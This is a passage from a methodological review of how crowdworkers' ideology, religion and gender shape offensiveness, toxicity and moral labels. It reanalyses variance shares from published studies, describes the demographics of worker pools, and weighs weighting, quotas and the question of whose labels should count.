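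The gap most likely arises because Forbes and colleagues fitted eight coefficients and Hu and Collier fitted many more. With a separate coefficient for every category of age, class and household, a model can fit the habits of a few prolific workers. For this label, workers also recorded the verdict already contained in a rule, so their own morals could have little effect on it. The 9.7% is therefore poor evidence that traits matter more for moral acceptability than for offensiveness.

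### Do any average effects survive a stricter test?

Maurer and colleagues tested individual traits in four datasets of harmful language, with random intercepts for both annotators and items. Their models included up to 19 annotator characteristics, many linguistic features such as the number of slurs, and combinations of these. Each model had between 455 and 1,652 effects.

With so many effects, some would look important by chance. The researchers therefore used Bayesian regression with a horseshoe prior, an initial assumption that most effects are close to zero. This pulls weak or uncertain estimates towards zero and leaves strong ones nearly unchanged. They kept an effect if zero fell outside its 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value under the model.

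| Dataset | Annotator characteristics with a surviving average effect | Examples of surviving combinations |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | None | Age and hateful words; gender and names of people |
| Measuring Hate Speech | None | Ideology and age; education and words that express uncertainty |
| D3CODE (offensiveness, 21 countries) | Care | Gender and slurs about prostitution; country and socioeconomic status |
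| Kumar and colleagues (toxicity) | Whether the comment is fine to see; whether it should be removed | Religious importance and whether the comment should be removed |

No trait's average effect survived in POPQUORN or the hate speech corpus, where most of the surviving effects came from linguistic features. In D3CODE, care survived in both halves of the annotators. In Kumar and colleagues' data, only the two opinions about the particular comment survived in all three samples analysed, which together made up about 16% of the dataset.

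Average effects can miss interactions between traits. In the hate speech corpus, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals.

Maurer and colleagues conclude that interactions are crucial. Average effects probably do miss a good deal, but the particular combinations are less certain, since only about half of the surviving effects in D3CODE replicated. The paper also doesn't report variance shares, so it doesn't show how much more variance the traits would explain in a model that included these combinations.

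### Does the stricter test contradict the effect of religion?

In the stricter model of Kumar and colleagues' data, religious importance remained a predictor only in combination with whether the annotator thought the comment should be removed. This may not be a failure to replicate their largest effect, because the two opinions included in that model are nearly restatements of the label. Somebody who finds a comment extremely toxic will usually also want it removed.

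As with the racist beliefs scale, controlling for a variable so close to the label would remove most of a trait's effect, whatever caused that effect. The result therefore doesn't refute the original finding that highly religious workers flag more comments.

The result shows that people's views on a particular comment predict their toxicity ratings more reliably than broad traits do. Maurer and colleagues recommend that dataset creators consider collecting these opinions, which could help with content moderation but don't explain why people disagree.

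### Can traits explain variance without a significant effect?

Hu and Collier report that traits explain 2.9% of the variance in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, but Maurer and colleagues report no surviving average effect for any trait.

Both can be true. Adding an annotator intercept hardly changed the coefficients in POPQUORN or in Hu and Collier's own models. It greatly increased the standard errors in POPQUORN, but marginal R² doesn't take those into account.

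Marginal R² therefore includes some chance variation, which we can estimate roughly from the published figures. The increase in standard errors implies that stable differences between workers make up about 17% of the variance in these ratings. The reanalysed model has 16 trait coefficients for 262 workers, so even irrelevant traits would explain 16/261, or 6%, of the variance between workers' averages by chance. That is about 1% of all label variance. If Hu and Collier used similar categories, subtracting this 1% from the original 2.9% leaves roughly 2%. Gender, age, race and education would then account for only about a ninth of the stable differences between workers.

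The horseshoe prior adds to the apparent conflict because it shrinks small, uncertain effects toward zero. With 262 workers, most small effects will be uncertain, but several of them can still explain 2% of the variance together. Finding no individual effect after shrinkage is therefore not evidence that the traits jointly explain none of the variance.

The choice of intercepts may also have affected Sap and colleagues' second study, which found no significant link between politics and ratings of anti-Black posts. Their model has a random intercept for each worker but none for posts, the reverse of Hu and Collier's approach. Differences between posts therefore end up in the residual, which makes a modest effect of politics harder to detect.

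### The 8% that isn't a demographic share

Mohammadi and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusion that demographic factors account for 8% of the variance in whether annotators called tweets sexist. They misread their own results. Their model had an intraclass correlation of 92.3%, which they attribute to differences between tweets, and they assign the remaining 8% to demographics and residual error combined.

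The published variances show where the 92.3% comes from. Adding the conventional residual of 3.29 for yes-or-no labels gives this breakdown:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The 92.3% figure is the sum of the first three rows, which cover tweets, annotators and language. Tweets alone account for about 79%. The remaining 7.7% is the residual, whose variance is set by convention at 3.29 whatever the annotators' demographics. The traits are fixed effects, which this calculation leaves out.

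These traits probably explain much less than 8% of the label variance. The largest coefficients in the model are −2.87 for living in Africa and 1.70 for being Black, which add up to about −1.16 for Black Africans. If a tenth of the annotators were Black Africans, their difference from everyone else would contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.16², or 0.12, to a total variance of about 43, which is 0.3%. The coefficient for women was only 0.055, so gender's share would be close to zero.

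Even the 79% for tweets may be too high. If three women and three men labelled each tweet, these variances imply that the women's majority would match the men's on about 85% of tweets, but Mohammadi and colleagues report 74%. They also gave extra weight to labels from rare demographic groups, which may have distorted the variances. The study also doesn't give a share for one country, because its annotators lived in 45 countries.

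### When traits explain more

Some traits explain a large share of the differences between annotators within one country. For *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) had 291 people in the United Kingdom rate 2,899 Facebook posts by news outlets, about 50 posts each. The researchers analysed seven-point ratings of emotional arousal, meaning how strongly a post stirred the reader. They fitted one model with traits and another with a separate intercept for each annotator to the same data, so the two can be compared, although arousal ratings are not moral labels.

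| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Posts only | 13.1% |
| Posts and 47 traits | 28.6% |
| Posts and annotator intercepts | 31.7% |

The traits alone explained 15.2% of the variance (marginal R²). Annotator intercepts, which capture every stable difference in how high people rate, raised the explained variance by 18.6 percentage points. The recorded traits therefore accounted for about four fifths of these stable differences, or slightly less after correcting for the number of traits. In POPQUORN, the comparable fraction was about a ninth.

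The choice of traits is probably the main reason for the contrast. POPQUORN's model used demographics, while the survey for Hu and Collier's news dataset also covered personality, trust in the media, news habits, reasoning style and emotional reactivity, which it measured with an established scale. People who report strong emotional reactions in general will tend to report strong reactions to news, so that scale overlaps with the ratings, much as the racist beliefs scale overlapped with ratings of anti-Black posts. The survey also recorded gender and political ideology, but the 15.2% covers all the traits together, and how much of it comes from those two is unknown.

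Personality and emotional reactivity might also account for some of the unexplained differences in offensiveness ratings. A worker who is easily upset may rate everything as more offensive, whatever her politics. Researchers can't test this with datasets that record only demographics.

### Do models learn about groups or about individuals?

A more demanding test is whether traits help a model predict labels it wasn't trained on. Hu and Collier tested this by describing each annotator in a language model's prompt. GPT-4's predictions explained 16% of the variance in a sample of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings without the description and 12% with it. Other models improved on some measures, but mostly by modest amounts. The failures are weak evidence against the traits, because a model not trained on the task may not have learned how different groups label.

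In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's labels. Each of the 5,002 annotators had a separate final layer, and annotators in the same group also shared a layer. As a control, the researchers assigned people to groups at random. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. The differences for men were also negligible.

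The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, religious workers flag more comments on average, but many flag fewer than the typical non-religious worker. However, these models had already learned from about 20 labels per annotator, so the experiment tested what group membership adds to a person's own record. That is much less than group membership can explain alone.

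In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets labelled by people in the United States, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text, with or without the annotator's ID number and with or without their gender, age, race and education.

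When the model had been given other labels by the same annotators, the four traits improved its predictions slightly on every task. Annotators' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding the traits brought no further gain. When the model had been given no other labels by the same annotators, the traits barely helped.

A further analysis explained the difference by comparing annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with annotators who shared a common combination. Nearly all the improvement came from those with unique combinations. The model had used the traits to identify individuals, so it had learned how a particular person labels rather than how a group does. The same process can inflate marginal R² when researchers calculate it from the same workers they used to fit the model, as in Social Chemistry 101.

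Neither study tested politics or religion, which have stronger links with moral values than gender does. Their score is also insensitive to small effects. A trait that explains 3% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only 1.5%, so it will seldom change which of five ratings is most likely. Basic demographics could therefore explain 2% or 3% of the variance even though they did not improve predictions for new annotators, but they are unlikely to explain 10%.

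### A defensible range

Ideology, religiosity and gender together probably explain between 1% and 5% of the variance in individual offensiveness and toxicity ratings by American crowdworkers. This range is a judgement from overlapping evidence, because no study reports a share for exactly these three traits. In Kumar and colleagues' data, how important religion is to the annotator explains about 2%, and politics and gender add little. The figure for Sap and colleagues' data is 4.5%, but many of the posts are about race, where politics should matter more than usual. Adding attitudes and online habits to the traits could plausibly bring the share to around 10%.

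The range depends on what researchers measure and how:

- It applies to single labels. The same traits could explain 15% or 20% of the differences between workers' average ratings.
- It assumes a varied set of texts. Sap and colleagues' correlation of −0.44 between conservatism and average racism ratings of anti-Black posts would shrink to about −0.22 for single ratings if it halved as in the invented dataset. Ideology alone would then explain about 5%.
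- It assumes that workers give their own opinions. Detailed rules would probably reduce the traits' influence.
- It covers only average shifts. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much more traits would explain if their effects could vary between texts.

No comparable estimate exists for everyday moral acceptability. The earlier calculations from moral foundations theory attributed 2.7% of the variance to religiosity, 1.4% to ideology and 0.3% to gender. Because the traits overlap, together they would explain less than the 4.4% sum. But those calculations concern acts like staying seated during a prayer. The survey answers about same-sex marriage and adoption suggest that the share could be several times larger for acts that Americans already argue about in politics.

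## Who is in the worker pool, and can a small effect change a dataset's labels?

Estimates of how much annotators' traits explain depend on who labelled the texts. If every annotator is liberal, ideology can't explain any of the variance in labels, but the labels will still reflect liberal views. So even when traits explain little of the variance, a different group of workers might have produced a different dataset.

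### Mechanical Turk in the early 2010s

Political scientists who used Mechanical Turk for surveys were among the first to compare its workers with the American public. In *Who are These People?*, Huff and Tingley (2015) put the same questions to 2,706 workers and 1,300 respondents to a national election survey in autumn 2012. Young workers had much the same politics as other young Americans, but older workers were more liberal than other Americans their age. Huff and Tingley had also collected data on 15,584 workers across their earlier studies, of whom 34% were Democrats, 22% were Republicans and 54% were men.

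In *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, Levay, Freese and Druckman (2016) gave 2,000 workers questions from the American National Election Studies. They compared the answers with those of 3,860 people who took the 2012 survey online as part of a national sample.

| | Mechanical Turk workers | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 58% | 28% |
| Republican | 15% | 28% |
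| Atheist or agnostic | over 40% | 10% |
| Attend religious services | 29% | 55% |
| Men | 54% | 48% |

The workers also differed on moral questions. They were more supportive of same-sex marriage and unrestricted abortion, and more of them opposed the death penalty.

Lewis, Djupe and colleagues (2015), in *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers*, compared five samples of workers with the 2012 General Social Survey. The samples had a larger share of secular people and smaller shares of Catholics and evangelical Protestants than the survey. Levay and colleagues found no such differences in religious affiliation, but both studies found that workers were less religious than the public.

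### More recent samples

Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 workers in the United States from each of Mechanical Turk and Prolific for *Whose Preferences?*, a study of fairness judgements. Democrats made up 54% of the Mechanical Turk workers and 53% of the Prolific workers, while Republicans made up 25% and 16%. Close to half of the workers from each platform were women.

A team's entry requirements can shrink the pool a great deal. Agis Lerner and colleagues wanted people who had completed at least 5,000 tasks, but on Prolific this would have left only about 300 people, so they lowered the threshold there to 1,000. On Mechanical Turk, they accepted 140 of the first 500 submissions, because many seemed to come from bots or workers who had made no effort.

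Prolific also offers a "representative sample" with quotas for some traits. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI), used this option to survey 1,510 Americans in late 2024. It gave the same survey to 1,099 people from commercial panels, selected to match the census. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), the Prolific sample averaged 2.83 and the panel sample 3.14. In the Prolific sample, 36% had no religion, compared with 22% in the panel sample. These gaps are smaller than those of 2013, but the quotas and the change of platform could explain that. Like Prolific workers, the panel members had volunteered to take surveys, so they don't perfectly represent the public.

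The gender balance is therefore close to the national one, while conservatives and religious people are scarce. Pew Research Center (2026) places 21% of the American public in two firmly conservative groups and 17% in two firmly left-leaning ones. One of the conservative groups, Faith First Conservatives, stands out on religion, morality and social traditionalism. Pew's groups don't correspond to the party labels in the worker studies, but they don't show a national imbalance like the one on Prolific, where Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than three to one.

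### When a low R² reflects who is missing

A trait explains less variance when the people in a sample differ less on it, which statisticians call restriction of range. For two groups, with p as the share of workers who belong to the first, the formula is:

variance explained by group = p × (1 − p) × (gap between the groups)²

Suppose liberals call an item offensive with probability 0.6 and conservatives with probability 0.4. In a pool split evenly between the two groups, the variance due to ideology is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01. Half of the labels are "offensive", so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and ideology explains 4% of it. If 90% of workers are liberal, ideology explains only 1.5%, even though the two groups disagree as much as before.

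The loss can be greater when a trait matters mainly at one extreme. Suppose devout conservatives rate mockery of prayer one standard deviation more offensive than everyone else does. If they make up 10% of the public, the difference explains about 8% of the variance in the public's ratings. If they make up 2% of a worker pool, it explains about 2% of the variance in the pool's ratings. A pool of 100 workers would include only two of them, so a researcher could hardly estimate the difference.

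However, a pool that leans one way doesn't always have a restricted range. In the Sentience Institute's data, Prolific workers were more liberal on average than the panel, but their ideology also had about 30% more variance, with a standard deviation of 1.22 compared with 1.07. Similarly, a trait shared by 40% of workers varies more than one shared by 10% of the public, so the large number of atheists and agnostics on Mechanical Turk increases the variance in belief.

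Restriction of range is therefore a poor general explanation for the small shares of variance reported in published studies. Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data included many highly religious workers, so a lack of them can't be why religious importance explained only about 2% of the variance. Restriction of range is a more plausible explanation for narrower groups, such as very conservative evangelicals, and for datasets with few annotators.

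### How 4% of the variance can change a majority label

Suppose a team draws five workers at random from a pool and keeps their majority label. If each worker says "offensive" with probability p, the majority says so with this probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover the cases in which exactly three, four or five workers say "offensive". With the same 0.6 and 0.4 as before, different pools give these results:

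| Liberals to conservatives in the pool | Variance explained by ideology | Majority says "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| All liberal | 0% | 68% |
| Nine to one | 1.5% | 65% |
| Three to one | 3.0% | 59% |
| Two to one | 3.6% | 56% |
| Balanced | 4.0% | 50% |
| All conservative | 0% | 32% |

A trait that explains 4% of the variance in a balanced pool can thus change the chance of an "offensive" label by 36 percentage points. Making the pool more liberal raises that chance but lowers the share of variance that ideology explains, so judging pools by R² alone would make the most one-sided ones seem the least concerning.

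The 36-point difference is between two extreme pools, though. Replacing a two-to-one pool with a balanced one would lower the chance by only 6 points. Much of the uncertainty also comes from having just five workers. An all-liberal panel and an all-conservative panel would give this item different labels 57% of the time, but two all-liberal panels would also disagree 43% of the time.

Hiring more workers from the same pool reduces that noise and makes the labels more repeatable, but it also makes them depend more on the workers' politics. With 25 workers per item, the majority in an all-liberal group would say "offensive" 85% of the time, compared with 15% in an all-conservative group.

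Changing the mix of annotators doesn't change the labels of items on which the groups agree, or of most items on which both groups lean strongly the same way. If 95% of liberals and 85% of conservatives find a slur offensive, a majority of five randomly chosen liberals will call it offensive 99.9% of the time, and a majority of five conservatives 97% of the time. The same 10-point gap matters much more when each group is closely divided. At 55% and 45%, the majorities would call the slur offensive 59% and 41% of the time.

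The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many items are contested. If one item in ten resembles the example and the groups agree on the rest, replacing an all-liberal pool with an all-conservative one would change the overall share of "offensive" labels by 3.6 percentage points. Replacing a two-to-one pool with a balanced one would change it by 0.6 points, which few people would notice. But contested items tend to cluster by topic, so a model could learn a distinct slant on race or religion from a dataset whose overall statistics had barely changed.

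### Political images and Dutch texts

In *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), Andreu Casas and Nora Williams found statistically significant differences in labels by annotators' gender and political identity across a range of tasks. The differences appeared with both images from the United States and texts from the Netherlands, which makes them less likely to be peculiar to America. They aren't necessarily large, but even small differences can change a label when a majority decides. The study comes from political science, so it is only indirect evidence about moral labels.

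In their registered plan, *Labeler Characteristics Bias* (2022), Casas and Williams noted that researchers usually check how well annotators agree and move on if agreement is satisfactory. This check can't reveal a one-sided pool. In the example above, two random liberals agree on the item 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two random members of a balanced pool, so a team that chose its pool by agreement would slightly prefer the liberals.

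*Whose truth is it anyway* describes a preregistered Dutch experiment and a close replication in the United States. In both, annotators' traits, such as ideology and political knowledge, could affect how they judged political stances. Stance should be easier to label than offensiveness, because the writer of a text usually has a position that annotators can get right or wrong. If ideology affects even stance labels, it probably affects moral labels too.

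Casas and Williams consider three ways to deal with such differences:

- adjusting individual labels according to who gave them
- weighting the combined labels to match the demographics of a target population
- modelling the differences between subgroups deliberately

Adjustment suits cases where one group is harsher or more lenient than the other by a similar amount on all items. A team could estimate the average gap between liberals and conservatives and adjust the ratings to remove it, though it would have to decide which group's level is correct or choose a point in between. In offensiveness ratings, the gap varies by item. Suppose conservatives rate racist posts 0.4 points lower than liberals do and swearing 0.2 points higher, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Conservatives' ratings are then 0.1 points lower on average, so the team adds 0.1 to each of them. This narrows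 the gap on racist posts only to 0.3 and widens the gap on swearing from 0.2 to 0.3.

Modelling the subgroups avoids this problem because it can estimate a separate gap for each kind of item. For example, it might estimate that 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives find a post offensive. This preserves the disagreement, but anyone who needs a single label must still decide how to combine the two figures. Modelling subgroups also takes many more ratings. If only three conservatives rate each item, the estimated share who find it offensive has a standard error of 28 percentage points, so the model also has to use information from similar items.

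### Weights and quotas

Weighting combines the groups in proportion to their shares of a population:

weight of a worker in group g = g's share of the population / g's share of the pool

weighted label = sum of (weight × label) / sum of weights

If liberals outnumber conservatives two to one in the pool but the population is evenly split, each liberal gets a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and each conservative 0.5/0.333 = 1.5. With many workers per item, these weights bring the expected share of "offensive" labels in the example from 53% back to 50%.

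Weighting works much less well with five workers per item. In this pool, 13% of items would get no conservative annotator, so they would have no conservative label to weight. If 16% of the pool were Republican, as in Agis Lerner and colleagues' Prolific sample, 41% of items would have no Republican annotator.

Large weights also make results noisier. In the example of the devout conservatives, two workers out of 100 represent 10% of the public, so each gets a weight of 5, and a careless error by either one counts five times. The effective sample size, calculated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), falls from 100 to about 75.

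Quotas deal with the gaps during recruitment:

annotators from group g per item = g's share of the population × annotators per item

A quota can guarantee that every item gets at least one conservative annotator, as in Sap and colleagues' second study. But recruiting scarce groups takes time and money, and each added trait multiplies the number of groups to recruit. Two levels each of ideology, religiosity and gender give eight combinations, more than the number of annotators most items get.

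Quotas also control only the traits they cover. POPQUORN's sample matched the population on sex, age and race, but this does not guarantee a match on politics or religion.

### Are workers typical of their groups?

Both methods assume that the workers in a group resemble the group's members who aren't on the platform. A conservative who is paid to rate online comments may be younger, less devout and more used to swearing than other conservatives. If so, giving his label more weight would not bring it closer to the labels they would give.

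Levay and colleagues controlled for nine features: age, gender, race and ethnicity, income, education, marital status, religion, ideology and partisanship. This considerably shrank most of the differences in political attitudes and behaviour between workers and the national sample, although 25 of the 39 remained statistically significant. Support for government health insurance, for example, still differed by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. But the gap on the death penalty, one of the few plainly moral questions, remained large.

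The Sentience Institute's results are less encouraging. Its two samples still differed significantly on 82% of questions after they were weighted to match the census. 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the panel. A model with traits such as age, politics and experience with AI accounted for only 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. Prolific workers use AI unusually often, so weighting may work especially badly on this topic. But the results suggest weighting by a few recorded traits won't reliably make workers' moral opinions match the public's.

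### Fairness judgements and the models trained on them

Agis Lerner and colleagues studied a label closer to moral judgement than an offensiveness rating is. They showed workers pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as a question about how many Muslims live in a town and the same question about Lutherans. Workers judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of the comments, and predicted how the average American would answer.

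The study used 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Each of the 1,000 workers judged 20 of them. The table gives the odds of a worker saying that unequal treatment would *not* be unfair.

| Comparison | Own opinion | Average American's predicted opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Independents and Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| Men and women | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.97 (not significant) |

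Independents were the most likely to want equal treatment, so a left-to-right scale would not capture this difference. The gap between Independents and Democrats is modest. If 44% of Democrats' answers accepted unequal treatment, about 39% of Independents' would. Age and education also had significant effects on workers' own opinions.

The regression treated each worker's 20 answers as independent, so it overstates the evidence for all these effects. If each worker's answers are as similar as in the invented dataset, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. Even the gap between Independents and Democrats would then probably not be significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. Some workers certainly had fixed habits, since about 8.5% wanted equal treatment for every pair, often because they opposed moderation altogether.

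The researchers then trained language models on labels from different groups. Here they used predictions of the average American's answer, because most of the additional data they needed contained no personal opinions. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on labels from | Tested on Democrats | Tested on Independents | Tested on Republicans | Tested on everyone |
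|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57.7% | 63.9% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Independents | 57.5% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Republicans | 58.0% | 63.8% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Everyone | 58.6% | 66.9% | 60.3% | 62.4% |

The politics of the annotators who supplied the training labels made almost no difference to accuracy. A model trained on Democrats' labels predicted Republicans' labels about as well as one trained on Republicans' labels did. This doesn't prove that the two models learned the same thing, because equally accurate models can still give different answers to individual pairs.

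Which group supplied the training labels made more difference for other traits. Models trained on white workers' labels scored 64.2% when tested on everyone's labels, and those trained on non-white workers' labels scored 58.3%. The scores were 62.3% for workers under 38 and 56.1% for older ones, and 62.9% for women and 61.6% for men. All three differences were statistically significant. But about two thirds of the annotators were white, so the racial gap may partly reflect the amount of training data. The significance tests also compared 20 training runs on overlapping samples of the same labels, so they show that the differences are stable for these workers, but new workers might produce different ones.

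Agis Lerner and colleagues also combined the models trained on single groups by majority vote, giving each group one vote regardless of how many workers it had. The combined model predicted the majority label significantly better than the model trained on everyone for nine of 24 groups defined by gender, race, age and party, and significantly worse for none. They suggest that combining the models reduces the influence of large groups. However, combining models often improves accuracy anyway, and the largest group, older non-white Democratic men, also benefited. Comparing this result with a combination of models trained on randomly chosen workers would have shown how much of the gain came from representing the groups.

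### Whose labels should count?

Weights and quotas require a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be. *Whose truth is it anyway* argues that researchers often confuse bias with valid disagreement. Correcting an annotator's misreading of an author's political position makes the label more accurate. But when two annotators both understand a joke about prayer and disagree about whether it is morally wrong, there is no fact to settle the matter, so any correction favours somebody's values.

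One option is to aim for labels that reflect the population's views. This has democratic appeal, since a system that judges everybody's remarks shouldn't depend on who happens to take online work. But it can leave a small group outvoted on insults aimed at its members. About 12% of Americans are Black. If a team drew five annotators per post at random from the population, 53% of posts would have no Black annotator, and very few would have a Black majority. It's also unclear which population to use, because a dataset labelled by Americans may train a model that people use in many other countries.

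Another option is to give more say to the people a text affects, who may recognise insults that others miss. Agis Lerner and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues (2022), who found that annotators were more sensitive to toxic comments about their own minority group. But deciding who is affected is difficult. A racist post has an obvious target, but the person whose post a moderator deletes is also affected. At the wedding, the worshippers may feel slighted by the guest who stays seated, and the guest may feel pressured to pretend. Letting believers decide what counts as irreverent would let one side settle a moral dispute. Members of the affected group may also disagree, so a team would still need several of them to label each item.

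A team can instead use prescriptive annotation, in which workers apply a stated rule that other people can read and criticise. The choice affects how the team treats the answers of workers who rejected all moderation. Those answers would be errors under a company's moderation policy, but in a survey of public opinion they would count like anyone else's.

Even teams with a detailed manual may want to leave some decisions to their annotators. Trager and colleagues trained their annotators to be consistent but told them not to ignore their own beliefs to reach agreement. They feared that pursuing maximum agreement would suppress real variation in how people perceive moral sentiment. Since their annotators were mostly liberal, the personal judgements the manual allowed were made mostly by liberals.

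The purpose of a dataset often determines whose labels it needs. A measure of public opinion needs labels from the whole population, a tool for protecting a targeted group needs labels from that group, and a tool for enforcing rules needs labels from annotators who apply those rules. The choice is harder for general collections of moral judgements, because their creators can't know how others will use them. Publishing individual labels with the annotators' traits lets users decide how to weight them, but the data will still lack judgements from people who were never in the pool.
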